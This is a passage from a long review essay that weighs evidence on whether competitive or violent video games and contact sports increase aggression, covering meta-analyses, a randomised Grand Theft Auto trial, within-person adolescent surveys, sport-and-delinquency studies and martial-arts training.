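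For *The Longitudinal Association Between Competitive Video Game Play and Aggression Among Adolescents*, Adachi and Willoughby (2016) surveyed 1,132 young adults, aged 19 on average, once a year for four years. They also reanalysed a four-year study of 1,492 adolescents, apparently the same students as before, so only the young adults provide new evidence. Competitive play predicted later aggressive behaviour in both age groups. It also predicted more aggressive feelings, which predicted more aggressive behaviour. This agrees with Dowsett and Jackson's finding that competition makes players angry in the short term, and suggests that some of the anger may outlast the match.

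These studies have three limitations. In a sample of 1,492, a correlation of 0.05 is statistically significant, so a significant link may be very small. The students also reported their own play and aggression, and some people admit more readily than others to long hours of gaming and to fights. Finally, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, could not confirm the 2016 results because the original data had been lost.

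Another problem is that the equations adjust for a student's aggression in a single year, which is an imperfect guide to how aggressive the student usually is. Suppose two boys report the same number of fights this year. One plays a lot of competitive games and is usually the more aggressive, but he has had a quiet year. Next year he returns to his usual level, and in the equations this increase looks like an effect of the games. The same error can also make aggression seem to increase play. We would therefore expect a link in both directions if competitive play and aggression each affected the other, but also if neither did and some lasting trait influenced both.

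In the long-term part of their research on Chinese adolescents, Chen, Wei and colleagues also linked competitive play to aggression, so more than one team has found this association. But that doesn't show what causes it.

A more recent survey of competitive players, by Watters and Rubin, examined anxiety. Most of the participants played League of Legends, according to PsyPost's *Playing video games to win is associated with higher anxiety levels* (2026). In this online game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and every player has a public rank. One player's mistakes can lose the match for the whole team, and players often get angry and abuse each other in the text chat. A survey of anxiety can't show whether the same players are also ruder to their families or colleagues outside the game.

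### The dispute over violent games

Many more studies have examined violent games than competitive ones, and many violent games are also competitive. Researchers usually summarise the studies of violent games with meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the larger ones.

The early meta-analyses reached opposite conclusions. *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (Kühn, Kugler and colleagues, 2018) reports that Anderson and colleagues (2010) found an average correlation of 0.18 between violent games and aggressive behaviour in experiments, and that Greitemeyer and Mügge (2014) found 0.19. Anderson's team concluded that violent games are a cause of aggression. *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?* (Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, 2024) cites Ferguson and Kilburn (2009) for the view that the effect is negligible after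 correcting for publication bias. This bias arises because journals publish significant results more readily than null ones, and it makes the average of published results too high. In 2017 Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder reanalysed the studies in Anderson's meta-analysis and concluded that it had overstated the evidence for short-term effects.

In 2013, 230 scholars wrote to the American Psychological Association to warn that the research was too inconsistent to support policy statements on media violence (Etchells, Gage and colleagues, 2016, *Prospective Investigation of Video Game Use in Children and Subsequent Conduct Disorder*). In a 2020 resolution, the association accepted that violent games had a small, reliable link to aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but said there was not enough evidence to say that the games cause violence. Both statements can be true, because violence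 is only the most severe form of aggression.

The most relevant meta-analyses for changes in disposition combine longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 such studies and found an average link of 0.078 between playing violent games and later aggression, after controlling for other influences. Drummond and colleagues combined 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a link of 0.059 (95 percent confidence interval 0.034 to 0.084).

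These two averages are almost the same, and the interval around Drummond's includes Prescott's. Yet Prescott and colleagues concluded that there was a meaningful long-term relationship, while Drummond and colleagues concluded that there was not. Converted from correlations to standard deviations, the difference in aggression between heavy and light players would be 0.16 SD on Prescott's estimate and 0.12 SD on Drummond's, with heavy players more aggressive. Researchers who believe that violent games cause aggression also describe the typical effect as "not large", for example in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*.

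Researchers disagree partly about how large an effect must be to matter. Before they began, Drummond and colleagues publicly committed to treating any effect below 0.10 as too small to support the hypothesis. They admit that this threshold is debatable. One reviewer of their article wanted it as low as about 0.04, and another as high as about 0.2. Funder and Ozer have argued that an effect of 0.05 can be important if it is reliable and accumulates with repetition.

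Drummond and colleagues reply that violent games do not seem to have a cumulative effect. In their data, the link between violent games and aggression was slightly weaker in studies with longer follow-up periods. Prescott and colleagues had found a stronger link over longer periods, but only in one of their two statistical models, which Drummond and colleagues argue was the less suitable one.

A long follow-up is a poor test of whether the effect accumulates, though. A study that measures play at age 12 and aggression at 17 covers five years, but many of the heavy players may have quit within the first year. The effect measured across the whole group could then fade even if it grew steadily in those who kept playing. To test accumulation properly, researchers would have to compare people who played heavily for five years with people who did so for one.

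Researchers also disagree about whether the link is causal. Drummond and colleagues found that the result depended strongly on how researchers measured aggression and violent play.

| Feature of the study | Average link in studies with it | Average link in studies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, standard measure of aggression | 0.026 (17 samples) | 0.113 (11 samples) |
| Measure of aggression validated in clinical settings | −0.005 (5 samples) | 0.070 (23 samples) |
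| Independent ratings of how violent the games are | 0.028 (12 samples) | 0.079 (16 samples) |

Researchers without a fixed measure of aggression can score it in several ways and report the one that gives the strongest result, as with the noise blasts in the reaction time task. When players rate the violence of their own games, aggressive players may rate the same game differently from others. Drummond and colleagues gave each study a point for each of six good practices, which included avoiding these two problems, asking more than one person about the child's behaviour, adjusting for sex and earlier aggression, and registering the analysis in advance. In the ten samples with at least three points, the average link was 0.012, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.034.

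If this last figure is right, there is almost no effect to explain. It is further below both overall averages than chance would easily produce. Drummond and colleagues also found an average of 0.114 in articles that cited no conflicting research and 0.032 in articles that cited some, which suggests that researchers' expectations influence their results.

That could apply to both sides. Only two of the 28 samples came from studies with registered analyses. Both studies found no effect, and Ferguson, one of the meta-analysis's three authors, was also an author on both. The comparison of the ten best samples was exploratory, not part of the registered plan. And clinical questionnaires may be better at identifying children with serious behaviour problems than at detecting a slight increase in shoving and insults. An average near zero on these measures therefore doesn't completely rule out a small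 effect on everyday aggression, but it does make the larger estimates hard to defend, since they depend on the studies that left researchers the most room for choice.

Choices about measures and controls can change a study's result, as happened with one set of British data. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, asked 1,004 adolescents aged 14 and 15 which games they had been playing, and asked each adolescent's carer about aggressive behaviour in the past month. They took the violence ratings from official European and American classifications, registered their analysis in advance, and found no link between violent games and aggression. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reports a reanalysis of the same data that did find a link, after the researchers built a more detailed measure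 of violent play and dropped controls they considered excessive.

An analysis can control for too much. If violent games made a boy impulsive and his impulsiveness led to fights, adjusting for impulsiveness would hide part of the effect. But someone who reanalyzes data already knowing the original result can choose among many changes that look reasonable, which preregistration is meant to prevent. Both analyses also used data from a single point in time, so neither could show whether the adolescents had changed.

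### A randomised trial lasting two months

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. Kühn and colleagues recruited 90 adults aged 18 to 45 who had played few or no video games in the previous six months, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group played Grand Theft Auto V, in which players advance through robberies and other violent crimes. Another played The Sims 3, in which players look after the homes and social lives of simulated people. The third played nothing. Thirteen people dropped out, leaving 25 in the Grand Theft Auto group, 24 in the Sims group and 28 in the group that played nothing.

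Kühn and colleagues told participants to play for at least half an hour a day for eight weeks. On average, the Grand Theft Auto players played for 35 hours and the Sims players for 32. The researchers tested everyone before the eight weeks, at least a day after the last session, and again two months later. The delay of a day means a passing mood could not easily affect the results.

The researchers used 52 measures of aggression, empathy, impulsiveness, mood and mental control. On the physical aggression scale of the Buss-Perry questionnaire, the Grand Theft Auto group averaged 1.99 before playing, 2.03 afterwards and 1.95 at the follow-up. The group that played nothing averaged 1.94, 1.87 and 2.08 at the same three points. The Sims players started lower, at 1.55, and finished at 1.50.

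Four comparisons on each of 52 measures gave 208 tests. About ten should have been significant by chance, and eight were. Only three of the eight suggested harm from the violent game, and none was significant after a correction for the number of tests. One apparent sign of harm was a rise in scores on a word-completion test of aggressive thoughts, from 0.11 to 0.19 in the Grand Theft Auto group but only from 0.15 to 0.17 in the Sims group. However, scores also rose from 0.12 to 0.19 in the third group, which played no game, so the violent game probably did not cause the increase.

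How large an effect could the trial have missed? Kühn and colleagues calculated that each test could reliably detect an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after the strictest correction. This seems optimistic for groups of about 25. People's scores on the second and third tests correlated at about 0.68 on average. If scores on the first and second tests correlated about as strongly, the spread of individual changes was about √(2 × (1 − 0.68)) = 0.80 SD. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference between the two gaming groups, is then:

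0.80 × √(1/25 + 1/24) ≈ 0.23 SD

The true difference would have to be about 2.8 times as large, or 0.64 SD, to have an 80 percent chance of producing a significant result. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.30. If violent play raised aggression by 0.16 SD, as Prescott's average would suggest, a single test in this trial would have detected it only about one time in nine. The chance was lower at the two-month follow-up, because most of the questionnaire comparisons included only about 39 of the 49 people in the two gaming groups.

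The Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit the assumptions of no effect and some effect, gives a similar impression. The typical result favoured no effect by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4, depending on the comparison. This is weak evidence, but the large number of measures strengthens it somewhat, since a broad change in disposition should have shown up in several of them.

The trial is therefore good evidence that two months of Grand Theft Auto does not make ordinary adults markedly more aggressive. It can't exclude a small effect, and it is weak evidence about children or about ten years of play. It measured aggression with questionnaires, word tasks and a frustration task, none of which gave participants an opportunity to harm another person. It also didn't test competition, because the story in Grand Theft Auto is for a single player and neither game was chosen for being competitive.

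### Changes within the same adolescents

Lacko and colleagues tried to remove all stable differences between people from their analysis. They surveyed 3,010 Czech adolescents, aged 11 to 16 at the start, four times at six-month intervals between June 2021 and December 2022. Participants named up to three games they played most and answered six questions about their physical and verbal aggression. The researchers scored each game's violence from 0 to 5, using ratings from the review organisation Common Sense Media where available and from two trained students otherwise.

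Their statistical model separates each person's average from their deviations at each survey. It uses only these within-person deviations to test whether playing a more violent game than usual leads to more aggression than usual six months later.

Adolescents who played more violent games on average were also more physically aggressive on average (correlation 0.24) and slightly more verbally aggressive (correlation 0.12). Deviations from these averages showed no such pattern.

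| Period | Effect of violent play on later physical aggression | Effect of violent play on later verbal aggression | Effect of physical aggression on later violent play |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second survey | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Second to third survey | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Third to fourth survey | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.12 |

None of the six effects of violent play on aggression is statistically significant, and only one is above zero. The first and third effects of aggression on play are significant but have opposite signs, so they don't support a consistent selection effect either. Each estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.08 to ±0.11. A true effect of 0.06 would be compatible with the estimates for some periods, but the estimates as a group don't suggest one.

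The 0.24 correlation between the averages is enough to produce a link about as large as the one Drummond and colleagues found, and most of the slightly larger one that Prescott and colleagues found. Suppose that violent play and aggression have no influence on each other, that people's stable levels of the two correlate at 0.24, and that 60 percent of the variation in each year's answers reflects those stable levels. The rest is random. Then violent play in one year correlates with aggression in any year at 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144, while aggression correlates with itself from one year to the next at 0.6. The coefficient b in the usual equation comes out as:

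b = (0.144 − 0.144 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.144²) ≈ 0.059

This is exactly the average that Drummond and colleagues found, though that is a coincidence. The assumption of 60 percent is realistic. In *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, a three-survey study of Chinese pupils, the coefficients linking each measure to its own previous value ran from 0.43 to 0.73. Any share in that range gives a b of about 0.05 to 0.06. The calculation also gives the same coefficient in the other direction, from aggression to later play, which is the two-way pattern that Adachi and Willoughby found for competitive games. It shows that links of this size need no causal explanation, though it doesn't prove that the links they found are spurious.

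Other within-person studies have had mixed results. Lacko and colleagues describe two by Teng and colleagues, each with three surveys. In the 2019 study, increases in violent play went with increases in aggression, and in the 2022 study, violent play predicted bullying. In both, participants rated the violence of their own games. Kersten and Greitemeyer (2022) questioned people in up to 27 sessions and found an effect of 0.01 in one study and no significant effect in another. Johannes and colleagues (2022) used game companies' records of playing time, so they didn't have to rely on players' memories. They found no discernible effect on aggressive feelings among players of Apex Legends and Outriders. This is one of the more relevant results for competition, because teams in Apex Legends fight to be the last one alive. But it concerns feelings rather than behavior, and existing players may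 no longer react to the game as newcomers do.

The psychologists Teng and Bushman (2026) then challenged the Czech study, using its own published data, in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*. They object to its measures, its missing data and the complexity of its model, among other things. They also find it suspicious that the more empathetic adolescents in the study were more aggressive. When they fitted simpler models with a different measure of violent play, they again found that adolescents who generally played more violent games were more aggressive. Within individuals, however, more violent play was followed by less aggression and by a decrease in cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what other people feel.

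In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) responded to criticisms of their analysis by rerunning it in several ways. Some of the criticisms matter little. For instance, splitting the large model into two smaller ones barely changed the results. The missing data are harder to dismiss, since only 1,052 of the 3,010 adolescents answered the fourth survey. Lacko and colleagues reached the same conclusions with two methods of handling the missing data. But no such method can fully correct for dropout if adolescents left because they were becoming more aggressive, and the answers of those who stayed can't show whether that happened.

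Teng and Bushman's best objection is to how violent play was scored. Lacko and colleagues used the rating of the most violent game each participant named. A boy who goes from playing a violent shooting game one hour a week to twenty therefore keeps the same score, although a theory of rehearsal would predict a large effect. The original study had not recorded the time spent on each game. In their reply, Lacko and colleagues tried the sum of the ratings, the average, and the average multiplied by overall playing time. Some results changed, but no version consistently supported the General Aggression Model. This is reassuring, though overall playing time is only a rough substitute for hours of violent play.

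Lacko and colleagues also found errors in Teng and Bushman's reanalysis. One participant had named games with ratings of 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but the reanalysis file gave 4. Across all participants, the averages in that file correlated with the correct ones at only about 0.88. The decrease in empathy also disappeared when Lacko and colleagues used another version of the model, which they argue was preferable by Teng and Bushman's own criteria. This leaves little support for the one within-person result that favoured the General Aggression Model.

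The two teams' main results are closer than their conclusions. Neither found that adolescents became more aggressive after playing more violent games than usual. Teng and Bushman's negative association is weak evidence for catharsis, the idea that violent games calm players down, because it depends on how the analyst measures violent play. Proponents of the General Aggression Model have also long rejected catharsis.

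The remaining dispute is about where to look for a long-term effect. Teng and Bushman argue that by age 11, when the earliest of these surveys start, years of play may already have made some children more aggressive. This would appear as a stable difference between adolescents instead of a change within them. Lacko and colleagues reply that the relationship between play and aggression should then differ between older and younger participants, because the older ones have played for more years, and that neither team found such a pattern.

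Their answer is reasonable but not decisive. Most of the effect could come in the first few years and then level off, and Prescott's meta-analysis did find stronger links in younger participants. But if the effect is visible only in stable differences between people, as Teng and Bushman argue, surveys of adolescents can't distinguish it from a selection effect. Lacko and colleagues add that a theory compatible with positive, null and negative results can't be tested. Researchers could avoid these problems by starting their surveys before children begin to play.

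Research on competitive games has not had the same scrutiny. The young adults in Adachi and Willoughby's study answered four annual surveys, enough for the kind of within-person analysis that Lacko and colleagues carried out. But the data have been lost, so nobody can check whether those young adults became more aggressive after years in which they competed more than usual, or whether the more competitive players were more aggressive all along.

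## Contact sports and violence off the field

Contact sports are a tougher test than video games of whether practice in beating opponents makes people violent elsewhere, because nobody gets hurt in a video game. Wrestlers and American football players spend years learning to overpower other people, and coaches, teammates and crowds reward them for doing it well. A legal tackle isn't aggression in the strict sense, but it is much closer to a blow in a fight than pressing a button is. If rehearsal forms habits as the General Aggression Model describes, players of contact sports should get into more fights outside their sport than other athletes do. We should not see this difference if players bracket their morality, relaxing their usual moral standards only during play.

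### Separate moral rules for the game

Bredemeier and Shields (1984), in *Divergence in Moral Reasoning About Sport and Everyday Life*, gave 120 high-school and college students hypothetical moral dilemmas, some set in sport and some in everyday life. The students were basketball players, swimmers and people who played no sport.

In research of this kind, the maturity of someone's moral reasoning depends on the reasons they give, whatever they decide. Suppose a coach orders a player to injure the other team's best striker. One player refuses because the referee might send him off. Another refuses because the striker came to play football and never agreed to be hurt. Only the second player considers the striker's interests, so his reasoning counts as more mature.

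Kavussanu and Ring (2021), in *Bracketed morality in adolescent football players*, report that Bredemeier and Shields found some evidence, in this and later work, that both athletes and people who played no sport reasoned more egocentrically about sport than about daily life. If people who never compete also relax their standards when they imagine a match, the gap is probably part of how most people think about games, and athletes need not have acquired it by playing. Children seem to learn it as they grow up. In two studies of 10- to 13-year-olds at a summer sports camp, Bredemeier found the gap only among the older children.

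People don't always act as they reason, so in *Bracketed Morality Revisited*, Kavussanu and colleagues (2013) asked two groups of students (331 and 372) how they behaved in sport and at university. The students said they harmed or cheated opponents more often than they did fellow students, and helped teammates more often than they helped fellow students.

Kavussanu and Ring asked similar questions of younger soccer players, first 190 boys and then 602 boys and girls. The players rated how often that season they had done things such as trying to injure an opponent, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). They then rated how often they had done the same things to classmates that school year. In the larger study, 12-year-old boys treated opponents slightly better than classmates, by 0.16 points. Boys aged 15 treated opponents worse than classmates by 0.14 points, and boys aged 18 by 0.44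 points. Girls treated opponents worse than classmates by 0.16 points at every age.

The players also excused harm more readily in sport than at school. For example, they agreed more that insults don't really hurt anyone. But this accounted for only 0.03 of the average 0.13-point difference between how they treated opponents and classmates.

These comparisons show that older players apply different standards to opponents and classmates, but can't rule out that some aggression carries over from football. A boy who scores 3 for harming opponents and 2 for harming classmates might have scored 1 for classmates if he had never played football. The scale also mixes aggression with gamesmanship, such as distracting an opponent, which players have less reason to do in a classroom.

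Bracketing, the separation of conduct in a game from conduct outside it, depends on a clear boundary around the game. Both sides have agreed to play, a referee punishes the worst conduct, and the final whistle ends the contest. The separation should therefore be weakest where the boundary is blurred, for instance where opponents meet again at school, or where a boy's friends admire him for toughness on and off the field. Some early evidence suggests that bracketing can fail. *Sports Participation and Juvenile Delinquency* (Spruit, van Vugt and colleagues, 2015) cites a 1986 study in which Bredemeier and colleagues found less mature moral judgement among children who played contact sports. But children with less mature judgement may also be more inclined to choose such sports.

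### Fights and crime outside the sport

Kreager (2007), in *Unnecessary Roughness?*, used a national survey of American boys to compare school sports. According to Penn State's *Sports machismo may be cue to male teen violence*, he analysed 6,397 boys from 120 schools and took into account their earlier fights and other factors. Football players and wrestlers were more than 40 percent more likely to get into a serious fight than boys who played no sport. Basketball and baseball players did not fight more than other boys, and tennis players were 35 percent less likely to fight.

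Competition alone can't explain the difference, because all five sports have winners and losers. Football and wrestling are the two that most reward players for physically dominating an opponent. Adachi and Willoughby found the reverse in the minutes after a video game, when competition seemed to matter and violence did not. Perhaps a close race is enough to put people in a bad mood, while a lasting readiness to fight requires either practice with real force or friends who approve of fighting.

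Kreager's 40 percent figure may refer to odds, which statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes usually estimate. A 40 percent increase in odds raises the probability by less than 40 percent. If it does refer to odds, a boy who would otherwise have a 37 percent chance of a serious fight would have a 45 percent chance, rather than 52 percent.

Endresen and Olweus (2005) followed 477 Norwegian boys, aged 11 to 13 at the start, for two years. They studied what they called power sports (boxing, wrestling, weightlifting and East Asian martial arts). Boys who took part became more antisocial outside the sport, and Endresen and Olweus concluded that the sports partly caused this. The study led to heated debate in several countries.

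Two features of the result make physical practice a doubtful explanation. The increase included non-violent misbehaviour such as stealing, which boxers don't practise in training, as well as violence. The result also covers weightlifters, who don't fight an opponent. If weightlifting has the same effect as boxing, the cause is more likely to be something the two sports share, such as the people the boys spend time with. If its effect is smaller, combining the sports understates the effect of boxing.

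Begg and colleagues (1996), in *Sport and delinquency*, interviewed the same young people in New Zealand at 15 and at 18 to see whether sport keeps teenagers out of trouble. They found no significant link between sporting activity and aggressive behaviour. However, boys who were very active in sport at 15, and girls who were moderately or very active, were more likely to be delinquent at 18 than those who did little sport, even after adjustment for their delinquency at 15. Team sport had no significant link with either delinquency or aggression. The researchers did not report contact sports separately, though many New Zealand boys who play a team sport play rugby.

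Spruit and colleagues combined 51 studies of sport and delinquency, covering 132,366 adolescents. They counted only criminal acts outside sport and left out studies that measured only aggression or general bad behaviour.

| Type of sport or study | Average correlation with delinquency | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| All sport | 0.005 | 48 |
| Studies at a single point in time | −0.007 | 40 |
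| Longitudinal studies | 0.074 | 8 |
| Team sports | −0.003 | 19 |
| Individual sports | 0.057 | 5 |
| Contact sports | 0.031 | 9, together with non-contact sports |
| Non-contact sports | 0.009 | 9, together with contact sports |

Overall, young athletes were about as delinquent as other adolescents. Only the averages for longitudinal studies and for individual sports differed significantly from zero, and both were positive, meaning more delinquency among athletes. (The article's discussion links individual sports to less delinquency, which contradicts this result.) For violent and other serious crime, the average across all sports was −0.012, which did not differ significantly from zero.

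The contact-sport estimate is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about −0.005 to 0.067. At the upper end, players of contact sports would be about 0.13 standard deviations more delinquent than non-athletes, which is about as large as the disputed link between violent video games and aggression. The result is also compatible with Kreager's, because a boy can get into a serious fight at school that is never counted as a crime.

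Spruit and colleagues suggest that sport may have no effect on delinquency, or that its good and bad influences may cancel out in the overall average. For example, a trusted coach might keep one boy out of trouble, while another gets into trouble through heavy drinking with the team. They could not tell which explanation was right, because none of the studies had recorded what the coaches were like or how the teams treated fair play.

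Two smaller studies add little support for an effect of physical contact. *Sports participation and psychosocial health* followed 487 children and found that those in contact sports scored only 0.11 points higher than those in non-contact sports on externalising problems, which include aggression and rule-breaking (confidence interval −0.46 to 0.69). In *Relationship between Bullying and the Type of Physical Activity*, a Spanish survey from 2023, boys bullied others more than girls did in wrestling and football, but also in racket sports and fitness training. The survey measured everyone only once, so it can't show whether the sport or the bullying came first.

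### Friends who play

Kreager also looked at boys' friends. A boy whose friends all played football had a 45 percent chance of getting into a serious fight, according to Penn State, more than 8 percentage points higher than a similar boy with no football friends and almost 20 points higher than one whose friends all played tennis. Friends' participation in football explained the direct link between a boy's own participation and his fighting.

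Kreager's result suggests that football affects fighting mostly through what a boy's friends admire. If rehearsing tackles made boys violent, a boy's own playing should matter most and his friends' playing should matter little, because he rehearses nothing when they train. Kreager argues that boys rewarded for violence in the game learn that it also brings status elsewhere, and that they take cues from parents, coaches and the local community as well as from friends. In Pacific Standard's *Gridiron Violence Off the Field*, he suggests that tennis players fight less because their identity doesn't revolve around physical violence.

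This would also explain when bracketing fails. A player can keep the rules of the game separate from the rules of everyday life only as long as the people around him do so too. If the same friends cheer when he hits hard in a game and when he punches someone outside it, he has little reason to treat the two differently.

The evidence about friends is not conclusive, though, because boys choose their friends, and a boy who likes fighting may seek out football players. Players also tend to have teammates as friends, so it is hard to separate the effect of a boy's own football from that of his friends'. Kreager's result about friends also concerns only football, so it doesn't explain why wrestlers fight more. In wrestling, a boy's own practice could matter more.

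Norwegian research on masculinity suggests that violence also depends on where boys spend their time. The researcher Hauge, quoted by the Norwegian gender research site Kilden kjønnsforskning.no, says that football (soccer) players usually stay in their own neighbourhoods, while many weightlifters spend time in the city centre, where the company can be rough. Muscles earn a boy respect there and help him in confrontations. A boy might start lifting weights because he already spends his evenings in such a place. The setting would then explain both his training and his fights, and he would keep fighting even if he stopped training.

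### Strong boys and selection

Contact sports are especially open to selection effects, because players choose the sport and coaches then choose among them. Kreager suggests that pressure to win leads coaches to pick aggressive boys, but a coach who picked players only for their strength could end up with the same team.

*Aggressive-Antisocial Boys Develop Into Physically Strong Young Men* (Isen, McGue and Iacono, 2015) followed two large groups of twins in Minnesota from age 11 to 17. The researchers rated the children's aggressive and antisocial tendencies from teachers' reports and the children's own answers, and measured their grip strength. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Aggressive Boys Tend to Develop Into Physically Stronger Teens*, aggressive and unaggressive boys were equally strong at 11. The aggressive boys then gained more strength than the others, and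 differences in height and weight did not account for this. Girls showed no such pattern.

So a coach who picks the strongest 16-year-olds for the football or wrestling team will also tend to pick boys who were more aggressive at 11. Some of the difference between wrestlers and their classmates would then exist before training begins. The researchers suggest that hormones could affect both aggression and strength, or that aggressive boys may choose activities that build muscle. Contact sport could be one of these activities, in which case the aggression would also come first. But the study did not compare sports, and playing could still make aggressive boys more aggressive.

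Beaver, Barnes and Boutwell (2016), in *Exploring the Relationship between Violent Behavior and Participation in Football during Adolescence*, looked at selection by comparing pairs of siblings from the survey Kreager had used. Some siblings share more of their genes than others, and identical twins share all of them. If whether one sibling plays football predicts the other's violence better in more closely related pairs, genes must contribute to the link between football and violence. The researchers attributed 54 percent of the link to genes and 46 percent to experiences that siblings don't share. Football players still reported more violence after the researchers controlled for genetic influences, so a genetic tendency to do both can't explain the whole link.

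But these percentages don't fit a simple causal effect of football either. Beaver and colleagues estimated that genes account for 85 percent of the differences in who plays football. If football made boys violent and nothing else connected the two, genes would also account for 85 percent of the link, because whatever leads boys to play would lead to violence in the same proportions. Genes that made boys more likely both to play football and to be violent would raise that figure.

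The estimate of 54 percent is much lower. One possible reason is that an experience one brother has and the other doesn't, such as falling in with a particular group of friends, leads to both football and fighting. Another is that violent boys take up football. Genes would then account for about 62 percent of the link, the same as their estimated share of the differences in violence. Sibling studies estimate such shares imprecisely, so this is only weak evidence that the link is more likely to come from friends or from violent boys taking up football than from practice.

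Selection can also make sport look better than it is. HealthDay's *Want to avoid having a troublesome teen?* (2025) reports that boys who consistently took part in organised sport between the ages of 6 and 10 later had fewer symptoms of oppositional-defiant disorder, a pattern of arguing with and defying adults. Sport may have taught these boys to cooperate, but defiant boys are also less likely to stay in a team for four years.

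Kreager, Endresen and Olweus, and Begg and colleagues all tried to account for selection using the boys' earlier behavior. As in the video game surveys, adjusting for one earlier measurement probably leaves some of the selection effect. Comparing the same person's behavior in seasons with and without wrestling would be a stricter test.

### Does sport release aggression?

According to the theory of catharsis, a boxer should have less desire to hit anyone after a bout. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz popularised a version of this idea in the 1960s. He believed that an aggressive drive builds up in people until something releases it, and that sport releases it harmlessly. If he was right, players should become less hostile over a season, and people who take up contact sports should become calmer.

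Patterson tested the first prediction in 1974 by giving high-school football players a hostility questionnaire shortly before and after their season. The players became more hostile, while pupils in physical education classes did not. This is some evidence against catharsis, which predicts that hostility would fall. It is weaker evidence that football makes people hostile, because a change over one season could have many other causes, such as a run of defeats or the sudden end of a routine.

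Selection makes the second prediction harder to test. If aggressive boys chose wrestling and it calmed them, they might end up no more violent than their classmates, and Spruit's near-zero average could hide the calming effect. But Endresen and Olweus followed boys over time and found that those in power sports became more antisocial. Kreager found more fighting among football players and wrestlers even when he took their earlier fights into account, and he has rejected the idea that aggression on the field is cathartic.

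The anthropologist Richard Sipes (1973) tested the catharsis theory by comparing whole societies. He reasoned that if combative sports release aggression that would otherwise lead to war, they should be more common in peaceful societies than in warlike ones. He selected ten warlike and ten peaceful societies from anthropologists' descriptions. Nine of the warlike societies had combative sports, compared with two of the peaceful ones. If war and sport were unrelated, a difference this large in this direction would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. Sipes concluded that a culture that approves of fighting does so in both war and games.

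Critics often object that the societies in comparisons like this aren't independent of one another. Neighbours copy each other's games and fight in each other's wars, so twenty societies may amount to far fewer separate cases. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a society that expects to fight has good reason to train its young men through wrestling. Defenders of catharsis could add that the warlike societies might have been even more violent without their sports. Sipes's result therefore makes it hard to believe that combative sports are a substitute for war, but it doesn't show that they cause war. It also provides little evidence about whether individual wrestlers are calmer after a match.

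### Teaching the same techniques differently

If the attitudes around a sport matter more than its movements, the same kicks and throws should have different effects depending on who teaches them and how. Martial arts are a good test of this because some schools teach respect, self-restraint and fighting only as a last resort, while others teach only how to win.

The best-known comparison is Trulson's 1986 experiment, in which 34 delinquent American boys aged 13 to 17 trained for an hour three times a week for six months. One group learned traditional taekwondo, including its philosophy of respect and self-control. Another learned a modern version that taught the fighting techniques without the philosophy, and a third did ordinary sport and exercise. *Martial arts training and aggressive behavior in children and adolescents* (Deng, Ma and Luo, 2026) reports that aggressiveness decreased in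 the traditional group and increased in the modern one.

We would expect this result if moral teaching determines whether fighting skills carry over. But each group had only about eleven boys, so the true difference between two groups would have had to be about 1.2 standard deviations for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. As with the small experiments on games, the result probably exaggerates the true effect. Deng and colleagues also class the study as non-randomised. Aggressiveness was measured with personality tests, so we don't know whether the boys got into fewer fights.

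Later studies have not reproduced such a clear contrast. Deng and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of martial arts training, including Trulson's, with 1,352 children and adolescents in total. Judo was the most common martial art, and two judo studies reported more aggression, two reported less and two reported no change.

Only two of the 11 studies were randomised trials, and their results differ. Fung and Lee tested a ten-week programme that included Chinese martial arts and moral philosophy with 298 primary-school pupils in Hong Kong. They reported decreases in both reactive aggression, which is a response to provocation, and proactive aggression, which people use to get what they want. Deng and colleagues rate the trial as being at high risk of bias, partly because of how it dealt with pupils who dropped out. In a trial with fewer flaws, Moore and colleagues tested a ten-week school taekwondo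 programme, also with educational aims, with 243 Australian pupils aged 12 to 14 and found no significant improvement in aggressive behaviour.

Competitive training has not had consistent effects either. Harwood-Gross and colleagues taught karate, ju-jitsu and judo to Israeli boys for six months, and Lafuente and colleagues studied Spanish children who did judo or karate for the same period. Neither team found a clear change in aggression or anger. Deng and colleagues conclude that dividing programmes into traditional and competitive does not explain why some studies find more aggression and others less. The studies are few and mostly small, so they do not rule out a moderate effect of teaching.

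Reynes and Lorant followed 43 French boys, aged 8 to 10, for two years, a longer period than most studies cover. They found that the boys who did judo became more aggressive, while those who did karate did not. Differences in teaching may be the reason, but judo also involves far more grappling with a partner, and the boys or their parents had chosen the sport.

Many other studies have compared beginners with experienced practitioners. *Aggression in crime and sports* cites Nosanchuk's finding that students with higher belts were less aggressive, and *Latent class analysis of aggression in martial arts and combat sports* cites several studies in which people who had trained for longer were less aggressive. The usual explanation is that martial arts teach self-control, but students who can't control their temper may also quit or have to leave during the years it takes to earn a black belt.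 Experienced students are also older, and people tend to become less aggressive as they grow up.

To find out whether moral teaching makes the difference, researchers would need to randomly assign many pupils to learn the same techniques with or without it. They would also need to count fights at school over the following year rather than rely on questionnaires, because pupils who have spent months hearing about self-restraint know which answers their instructor wants.

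## Rival teams and the spread of hostility

Boys choose their own sports, so studies of athletes can't fully rule out a selection effect. Between 1949 and 1954, the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif tried to avoid this problem by creating the rivalry himself. At three summer camps, he and his colleagues divided boys into two teams and had them compete for prizes that only one team could win. They watched what the boys did to each other between the games.

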